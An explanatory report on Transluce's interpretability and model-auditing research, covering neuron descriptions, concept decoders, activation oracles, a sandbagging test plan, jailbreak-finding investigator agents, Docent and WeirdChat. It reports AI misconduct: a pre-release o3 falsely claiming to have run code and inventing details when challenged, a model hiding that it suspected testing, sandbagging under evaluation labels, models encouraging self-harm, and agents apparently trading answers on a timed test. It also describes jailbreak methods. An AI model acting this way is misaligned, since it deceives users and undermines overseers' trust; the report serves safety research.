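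Choi and colleagues made the somewhat unfashionable choice to describe neurons instead of sparse autoencoder features. They found neurons useful enough without having to train another network. Later evidence from the company Goodfire supports their choice. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) conclude that neurons are sparse, predictable and possible to describe concisely.

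### Monitor and the number 9.11

Transluce used these descriptions to build Monitor, an interface it released on the same day. Kevin Meng is the first of Monitor's six authors and Schwettmann is the last. The interface shows a user which neurons are involved in Llama's behavior, and an AI system groups neurons with related descriptions into clusters. The user can then suppress a whole cluster and see whether Llama's answer changes.

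Llama tends to answer 9.11 when asked whether 9.11 or 9.8 is bigger. The clusters that Monitor surfaced for this question included neurons for dates and for Bible verses. In both settings 9.11 comes after 9.8, since September 11 follows September 8 and verse 11 of a chapter follows verse 8. Huang, Choi and colleagues report in a later Transluce paper, *Predictive Concept Decoders* (2025), that suppressing the date-related neurons corrects this kind of error.

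That is good evidence that the neurons influence the answer, and better evidence than a description alone could give, but it doesn't fully explain the mistake. Suppressing the neurons might work for some unrelated reason, such as making Llama favor the number with fewer digits. Testing a pair such as 9.1 and 9.11, where the longer number is bigger, would help separate the two explanations. If Llama had been reading the numbers as dates, it should still get this pair right with the neurons suppressed.

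The descriptions may also be inaccurate. Choi and colleagues found "bible" neurons that were active on text unrelated to the Bible. Such a neuron might respond to numbered sections of any kind, in which case a user could suppress the right neurons and still misunderstand why it worked.

A reader who commented on the founders' letter, *Introducing Transluce*, reported using Monitor in the same way to fix a spelling mistake. Llama had answered that "berry" contains no r's. Monitor showed clusters about currency and Indian cities, apparently because "Rs" is an abbreviation for rupees. After the reader suppressed those clusters, Llama correctly answered two. This is an anecdote about one question, but it shows that someone outside Transluce could use the tool.

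### Training a model to answer the questions

Monitor's users still had to do much of the interpretation themselves. Choi and colleagues noted that even readable descriptions add up to a large amount of data, and that the automatic clusters were sometimes uninformative. In December 2024, Alexander Pan, Lijie Chen and Steinhardt introduced another approach, LatentQA, in which they trained a language model to take in another model's activations and answer questions about them in ordinary language.

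The Predictive Concept Decoder, which Transluce published in December 2025, adds a step that people can inspect. Schwettmann is the fourth of its five authors. Huang, Choi and colleagues argue that agents like MAIA are limited because they rely on general-purpose models that weren't trained for interpretability. Interpretability does have a natural training signal, because researchers can compare a prediction about a model's behavior with what the model does.

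The system has two parts, an encoder and a decoder. The encoder reads the subject model's activations at each token, *a*, and computes

*a*′ = *W*₂ · TopK(*W*₁ · *a* + *b*)

The encoder learns *W*₁, *W*₂ and *b* in training. *W*₁ measures how strongly each of 32,768 learned concepts is present, TopK sets all but the strongest 16 to zero, and *W*₂ turns those 16 back into a vector. The decoder is a copy of the subject model, Llama 3.1 8B, with a small set of extra trainable weights. It receives *a*′ and a question, but not the original activations. The encoder doesn't receive the question, so it has to pick out concepts that would help with many different questions.

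Training starts with passages of web text, cut into three pieces of 16 tokens each. Llama reads the first two pieces, the encoder extracts concepts from the second, and the decoder predicts the third. This requires no human labeling. The team then froze the encoder and trained the decoder on questions about what Llama assumes about a user, such as whether the user is married. Finally, they ran the 2024 description method on the concepts, so a person can look up which ones an answer was based on.

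In one test, the team asked Llama for prime numbers far down the list, such as the 9,950th. Llama could answer only when the question included the solution, which the prompt called a "top-secret shortcut". When asked whether it had used a shortcut, Llama tended to make up a clever mathematical trick. The decoder, given Llama's activations on the question, revealed the hint much more often than Llama did. But the best-performing version of the decoder lacked the 16-concept limit, which is the part that lets people check the answers. The hint was also in the text whose activations the decoder read, so the test shows that the decoder can detect a hint, which is easier than working out from the activations whether Llama relied on it.

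The limit reduced performance less on some jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into giving help it would normally refuse. When a prompt hid a request for dangerous instructions inside a story about a dream, the decoder with 16 concepts identified the harmful action 50% of the time, while LatentQA and asking Llama directly each did so less than 30% of the time. On a more complicated jailbreak, removing the limit more than tripled the decoder's score.

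Huang, Choi and colleagues also used the concepts to check surprising answers from the decoder. Llama's refusals of harmful requests usually cite the user's safety, but the decoder's answers mentioned legal liability about half the time. In 48 of 50 cases, one of the most active concepts had a description mentioning legal contexts. The team counts this as independent support, but it is rather weak, because the same description also covers full stops and references to future events, and a concept that broad could be active on many kinds of prompts.

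The evidence is stronger for the decimal comparisons. About 30% of the decoder's responses mentioned times and dates, and concepts related to dates were among the most active in over 90% of cases. This agrees with the earlier findings from Monitor, where suppressing date-related neurons changed the answer. To judge the 90% figure, a reader would also want to know how often the date concepts are active when Llama compares decimals correctly.

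The founders' case for Transluce depends on methods that improve with more computing power, and the decoder's results were mixed. It improved with more training text, but the quality of the concepts leveled off at around 100 million tokens, a tiny amount for language models. By then, ordinary sparse autoencoders that kept 50 features active had overtaken the decoder. The team attributed the plateau to the goal of predicting text, which may be too easy to force the encoder to learn more.

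### Activation oracles and text inversion

Other researchers extended LatentQA by training models, which they call activation oracles, on a much wider range of questions. In Anthropic's *Activation Oracles*, an oracle extracts a secret word from the activations of a model trained to hint at the word but never state it. The researchers report that increasing the amount and variety of training data is enough to improve oracles.

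*Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* reported less success with the publicly released oracles for Qwen3, a family of open-weight models. Their answers were often too vague to be proved wrong, and when pressed for specifics, they confidently fabricated details. Many apparent successes came from "text inversion", in which an oracle infers the words near the activation and paraphrases them. This gives users little information they could not have learned by reading the prompt. The same concern applies to the prime-number test.

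In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) tried to fix these problems. Among other changes, they trained the oracles on text the subject model had written and fed in activations from more layers. They describe the gains in capability as marginal, but they found the oracles considerably nicer to work with. They also released a set of tests for comparing oracles.

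Transluce has taken up the approach for models with more than a hundred times as many weights as the Llama model in its earlier work. Its *Research* page lists *Scaling Activation Oracles to Trillion-Parameter Models*, dated August 20, 2026. A larger oracle may read activations better, but it is probably also better at guessing an answer from a few nearby words, so tests that rule out text inversion matter more as oracles grow.

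### Fluent explanations and checkable ones

Anthropic's natural language autoencoders explain activations without being asked questions. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of the subject model together. One turns an activation into a written explanation, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from that explanation alone. In pre-release checks on Claude Opus 4.6, the method turned up cases in which Claude believed it was being tested but did not say so. The explanations' fluency is not evidence that they are true, because both copies start out as capable language models. Training rewards accurate rebuilding but does not explicitly reward faithfulness, so in principle the two copies could settle on a false sentence that happens to identify the right activation. The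 team therefore confirmed its case studies with other methods, a sensible practice for anyone using these tools.

Feng (2026), in *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*, makes the checking easier by returning to exemplars. Feng trains a model to write text that strongly activates a given direction in the subject model's internal space, and anyone can check this by running the text through the subject model. The generated exemplars activated 89% of sparse autoencoder features that were not in the training data, and they identified the concepts behind steering about as well as the autoencoders' explanations did. The reader still has to work out what the exemplars have in common, a step that MILAN automated in 2022.

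### Steinhardt's plan for an oversight model

In *Foundation Models for Oversight* (July 2026), Steinhardt plans an oversight assistant that would turn a question about a model into a short Python program that anyone can run as a check.

His worked example concerns sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. The program takes a description of a type of task, such as moderately difficult coding problems, and has a language model write 20 tasks that fit it. The subject model does each task twice, once with the label "[SAFETY EVAL]" at the top and once without. A judge model rates the skill shown in each reply from 0 to 10. The program outputs the task description and whether the average rating was more than 1.5 points lower with the label.

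Running the program answers the question for one type of task. Finding the types of task on which the model sandbags means reasoning backwards, from the result to the description, by sampling from

*p*(task description | gap > 1.5)

Steinhardt hypothesizes that any well-defined oversight question can be posed as an inference about a program's outputs. The programs could also change the subject model's activations or train it further before measuring what it does. The assistant would learn by predicting some of a program's outputs from the others, across a very large number of programs generated from published research papers. Later stages would train it to solve harder problems with checkable answers, and then to discuss the results in ordinary language.

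Steinhardt works through a range of oversight questions to show that they fit this form. His examples support the hypothesis in theory, but the staged experiments in his plan would have to test whether a model can learn to answer such questions in general. Transluce's results by then were narrower, mainly decoders that answer some questions about an eight-billion-parameter model. On November 6, 2026, the lab published *Scaling Laws for Finetuning Effect Prediction*, on predicting how further training changes a model, which is one small part of what the assistant would have to do.

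The plan's main attraction is that the training data "can never be 'wrong'", as Steinhardt puts it, because running a program always gives that program's true output. But the program may not measure what its name suggests. For example, if a subject model recognized the coding tasks as a test even without the label, it would underperform both times, and the program would report no sandbagging. Steinhardt wants people to run the code and examine the data themselves, and they would need to be good at spotting this kind of flaw.

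## Finding what models do: investigator agents, the o3 study and Docent

Steinhardt's planned oversight assistant would have to reason from a result back to the inputs that produce it. Transluce had been training models to do this for single prompts since 2024.

Testing can miss rare behaviors that appear once many people use a model. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous advice in one conversation out of a million. A test of 10,000 conversations has about a 1% chance of including such a case, but a service that handles a billion conversations will produce about a thousand. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) predict such risks by measuring how likely each test query is to produce the behavior, then extrapolating to far more queries than they tested. Their method starts from queries that the testers already have, while Transluce trains its investigator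 agents to write new ones.

### From a response back to a prompt

*Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents* (Li, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) describes in full the agents that Transluce had released with its founders' letter. Xiang Lisa Li of Stanford and Neil Chowdhury contributed equally, and Schwettmann is the sixth of seven authors.

The user gives the investigator a target, either an exact piece of text or a rubric, which here means a question about the response and the desired answer. The investigator then writes one prompt. There are usually many prompts that would work. To make a model write "over the lazy dog", one could start the sentence with "The quick brown fox jumps" or simply ask the model to repeat the phrase. Asking for repetition works for all sorts of text but reveals little about the model, so the team wanted investigators that find a variety of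 prompts. For exact text, the investigator is trained to maximize the average of

log *p*(*y* | *x*) − β₁ log π(*x* | *y*) + β₂ log *p*(*x*)

Here *y* is the target text, *x* is the prompt, *p* is the subject model's probability and π is the investigator's. The first term rewards prompts that make the target likely. The second rewards variety, because it is larger for prompts the investigator seldom writes. The third favors prompts that read like ordinary text. An earlier attack method, GCG, often produced gibberish, which is easy to detect and block. When β₁ and β₂ are both 1, the best possible investigator writes prompts in the same proportions as they come before the target in text generated by the subject model.

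Running a model on a prompt is easy, so the team began by giving the subject model many ordinary prompts and recording its responses. They then trained the investigator to guess each prompt from the response. The investigator learned to write prompts on the right topic, but few of them reliably produced the target. In the next stage, it wrote several prompts for each target, and the team trained it to prefer those that made the target more likely. It then often relied on a single strategy, such as asking for repetition. The last stage therefore repeated this training in rounds, with a penalty on prompts that earlier versions of the investigator would have written, which pushed each round toward a different strategy.

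Li and colleagues tested the investigators on 50 harmful requests that a model should refuse, with 25 candidate prompts for each. Against Llama 3.1 8B, investigators with only the first stage of training succeeded on 42% of the requests. The second stage raised this to 98% in one experiment and 100% in another. Adding the variety stage kept success at 98% and produced a much wider range of prompts. The team notes that the AI grader used for these figures sometimes counts a failed attack as a success.

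The same prompts worked on 26% of the requests with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and up to 28% with GPT-4o, although the investigator had never trained against either model. Its first training stage had used WildChat, a collection of real conversations that may include attacks written by people. When the team replaced WildChat with synthetic conversations, success stayed at 100% on Llama 3.1 8B but fell to zero on Claude and to at most 8% on GPT-4o. Much of the transfer to those two models may therefore have come from human-written attacks in WildChat.

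Given a rubric, the investigator first finds a response that would satisfy it, then a prompt that leads to that response. It got Llama to support common misconceptions in 85% of cases, and to show signs of disorders described in a psychiatric manual in 81%. The first training stage alone had already reached 82% and 76%, so later training added only 3 and 5 percentage points. Llama also served as both subject and judge. In one successful case, the target was the claim that a vampire's bite turns people into vampires, and the prompt was a dramatic first-person account of having been bitten. Llama continued in the same style, and the test counted this as a hallucination, though most readers would call it fiction.

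### A reward for nearly succeeding

An investigator can learn only if some of its attempts earn a reward. If a behavior appears in one response out of 100,000, almost every prompt the investigator tries will score zero, so the scores won't distinguish promising prompts from hopeless ones.

Chowdhury and colleagues at Transluce addressed this in *Surfacing Pathological Behaviors in Language Models* (June 2025), with a method that Schwettmann presented in her FAR.AI talk. Instead of waiting for the subject model to show the behavior, a second model, called the proposal model, writes responses that do show it. The researchers then calculate how likely the subject model was to write those same responses. This gives a lower bound on the subject model's tendency toward the behavior, which they call the propensity bound, or PRBO. It can be written as

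log E*ₚ*[exp(λ*S*)] ≥ E*_q*[λ*S* + log *p* − log *q*]

For each response to a prompt, *p* is the probability that the subject model writes it and *q* the probability that the proposal model does. *S* is a judge's score for how well the response fits the description of the behavior, and λ sets how much the score counts. E*ₚ* averages over the subject model's responses and E*_q* over the proposal model's. The inequality holds because the logarithm of an average is never smaller than the average of the logarithms.

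Suppose the judge gives 0 to responses that show the behavior and a very large negative score to all others. Then exp(λ*S*) is 1 for the first group and almost 0 for the second, so the left side is the logarithm of the behavior's probability. With graded scores, the left side reflects both how often the behavior occurs and how strongly.

For example, say the subject model answers a certain prompt with harmful response A with probability 0.0006 and harmful response B with probability 0.0004. The true rate is one in 1,000, and 100 ordinary samples would contain neither response about 90% of the time. If the proposal model writes A and B equally often, the right side is

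½ log(0.0006 / 0.5) + ½ log(0.0004 / 0.5) ≈ −6.93

This corresponds to a probability of 0.00098, just below the true 0.001. If the proposal model wrote A 90% of the time, the bound would drop to about 0.0008, which is still correct but less tight. The bound would be exact if the proposal model wrote A and B in the same proportions as the subject model, 60 to 40.

The bound also rewards progress that sampling can't detect. A change to the prompt might raise the behavior's probability from one in a billion to one in a million. The behavior would almost certainly not appear in a few thousand samples before or after the change, but with a good proposal model the bound would rise by about 6.9.

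A low bound does not show that a model is safe, because the proposal model may have missed the harmful responses that the subject model is most likely to give. An estimate from a handful of samples can also be too high, since the guarantee applies to the average. The method needs the subject model's probabilities for text that another model wrote. These are easy to get when the weights are public, and Transluce tested the open-weight models Llama 3.1 and 4, Qwen 2.5 and DeepSeek-V3. According to 3Blue1Brown's *Transluce*, a recruiting page on a mathematics education site, the agents found previously unknown behaviors, including models encouraging self-harm in response to ordinary-seeming prompts. In the case Schwettmann showed in her talk, a simulated user with anxiety and depression asked Qwen for help, and Qwen advised the user to injure themselves.

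### Code that o3 never ran

Two months before the PRBO report, Transluce had studied an early version of o3, which OpenAI let the lab use before its public release. o3 is one of OpenAI's "o-series" models, which reason at length before answering. Transluce published *Investigating Truthfulness in a Pre-Release o3 Model* on April 16, 2025. Chowdhury is the first of its five authors and Schwettmann is the last.

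This version of o3 had no tools and could not run code, so any claim to have run code was false. This made its honesty unusually easy to check. The team held some conversations with o3 themselves, had AI investigators hold many more, and used Docent to search the transcripts for false claims.

They found that o3 often claimed to have run code and, when challenged, defended the claim with invented details. In one conversation, it gave a large number that it said a program had generated and confirmed to be prime. When the user said the number was not prime, o3 said it had made a copying mistake. In another, it said it had done a calculation on a laptop, outside ChatGPT. The older o-series models o1 and o3-mini also made such claims more often than GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. Since the investigators were trying to bring out these claims, the comparison between models is more informative than the rates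 themselves.

The team offered several possible explanations. Some could apply to any language model, such as a tendency to go along with a user who assumes that the model can run code. Others concern the o-series. If training rewards only correct final answers, a model gets no reward for admitting that it can't solve a problem, and may learn to guess. The o-series models also lost access to their reasoning from earlier turns of a conversation, so a model asked how it had reached an answer might have had no record of its method and made up a plausible one.

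o3 may also have learned to use tools in training and then behaved as if it still had them. According to OpenAI's system card, the released o3 can use Python and other tools, so the results may not apply to o3 in ChatGPT. Outsiders could not tell which explanation was right without seeing how OpenAI trained the model. Transluce's 2026 pilot at OpenAI includes some training transcripts of the kind that might help. When TechCrunch asked about hallucinations in the new models in April 2025, an OpenAI spokesperson said that reducing them was an ongoing area of research.

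### Docent and the Terminal-Bench gap

The o3 team could look for one specific false claim, but people who run AI agents often know only that something has gone wrong and have to search transcripts to find it. A single collection can contain 400 million tokens. *Introducing Docent* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, March 24, 2025) presented a system for this search. Steinhardt and Schwettmann are the other two authors, and Schwettmann and Meng are its contacts.

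A user gives Docent the transcripts and a loose description of a behavior, such as "the agent cheats". Docent drafts a detailed rubric, which the user can correct after looking at examples. A language model then applies the rubric to the transcripts and returns those that match. Meng and colleagues also intended Docent to find faults in the tests themselves, such as broken tasks or problems with the software around an agent.

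Transluce's *Diagnosing a performance regression on Terminal-Bench with Docent* (February 2026) examines a fault of this kind. Terminal-Bench is a benchmark of complex tasks that agents carry out by typing commands into a computer terminal. On its public leaderboard, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Codex scored 36.9%, while the older GPT-5 Codex scored 43.4% with the same supporting software. To find the reason, the Docent team ran the benchmark again and got a wider gap of 11.4 percentage points.

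The team first found tasks that one model had failed and the other had solved. For each of more than 100 failed runs, a language model compared the transcript with a successful one and wrote a paragraph on the cause of the failure. The team then had Docent look for patterns across the paragraphs. GPT-5 Codex tended to make engineering mistakes, such as corrupting a file while writing to it. GPT-5.1 Codex tended to run out of time during slow jobs, such as training a model or installing large packages. The team checked this pattern against the whole dataset and found that GPT-5.1 Codex had timed out in 49% of its runs and GPT-5 Codex in 29%. The benchmark's instructions to the models never mentioned a time limit. On tasks where neither model timed out, GPT-5.1 Codex led by 7 points.

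The analysis took under an hour, and its steps came in a sensible order. The language model's paragraphs only had to suggest an explanation, because the team could then count timeouts directly. The 49% and 29% figures would still hold even if some paragraphs were wrong.

The 7-point lead is weaker evidence because leaving out every task with a timeout removes many of the slow tasks, and GPT-5.1 Codex might have failed some of those even with unlimited time. Transluce says only that the lower score "probably" comes from timeouts. Rerunning the benchmark with a longer limit, or telling both models about the limit, would test that. Someone who needs an agent to finish quickly might reasonably count a timeout as poor performance.

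### When the judge is wrong

Some behaviors, such as encouraging self-harm, take more judgment to identify than a timeout, and both Docent and the investigator agents leave most of those decisions to an AI model. The model's errors matter most when the behavior is rare. If it wrongly flags one harmless response in 1,000, and the behavior occurs in one response in 100,000, about 100 of every 101 flagged responses will be false alarms. Searching for prompts that produce the behavior makes this worse, because a prompt whose response is wrongly flagged earns the same reward as one that produces the behavior.

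Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *WeirdChat*, a public catalog of over 175,000 transcripts showing more than 1,300 patterns of unexpected behavior in six open-weight models. Schwettmann is the fifth of six authors. Some of the behavior is mild, such as making up a name for the user or, in the case of DeepSeek-V4-Flash, answering in Russian when asked about a moral dilemma in English. Some is dangerous, such as encouraging suicide. The first version of the self-harm judge counted advice to put ice on the skin as harmful, and the team found that automated searches often exploit such gaps.

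To fix this, they had a person label transcripts the search had found. Whenever the judge disagreed with the person, a language model revised the rubric, and they repeated this until the judge and the person consistently agreed. Each final rubric is a series of yes-or-no questions, which leave the judge less room for interpretation than a general instruction would.

This should remove many false alarms. It is probably less good at catching cases the judge misses, since people reviewed transcripts that a search had already picked out. The judge, Gemma 4 31B, was also one of the six models under study, so when judging its own responses it may have missed some of the same problems it missed when writing them. The catalog's transcripts are public, so people can check its entries, but they can't check the harmful responses that the judge missed.

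### From possible to common

Even a perfect judge would not show how often users encounter these behaviors. For each pattern in WeirdChat, Chowdhury and colleagues sampled many more responses to estimate how often the behavior recurs. Some behaviors appeared in 1% of responses and others nearly every time. But these rates are for particular kinds of prompt, so how often users encounter a behavior, and how much harm it does, also depends on how often they send such prompts.

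Schwettmann proposes simulating users when real usage data is unavailable. The simulations have to be realistic, which takes more than making each message sound natural. *Tools to generate realistic prompts help surprisingly little* describes a test with Petri, an automated auditing agent from Anthropic. A tool that supplied realistic prompts made the simulated user's messages somewhat more natural, but the audits still looked artificial because of how their stories unfolded and how harmful the scenarios were. The researchers suggest basing audits on real deployment data, which would again require access to that data.

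Mental health is a demanding test of Schwettmann's reply, and Transluce announced an evaluation in this area on August 31, 2026. People in distress may mention it only indirectly, or late in a long conversation. If simulated users stated their distress plainly, every model would look more perceptive than it is. A ranking of the models could still be accurate if this error affected them all equally, but not if some were much better than others at noticing subtle signs. Comparing the simulated conversations with real ones, and having clinicians review both, would show how far to trust the ranking.

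Agents that act on the public internet leave traces that outsiders can study without a company's data. In September 2026, Transluce published investigations of attempted hacking recorded on urlquery.net, a service that scans web addresses, and of agents that appear to have used aggressive techniques to get public data from US and Canadian government websites. According to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026), volunteers were also searching for such traces after Reuters reported that thousands of agents, believed to be OpenAI's, had used an abandoned German wiki to trade answers on a timed test.
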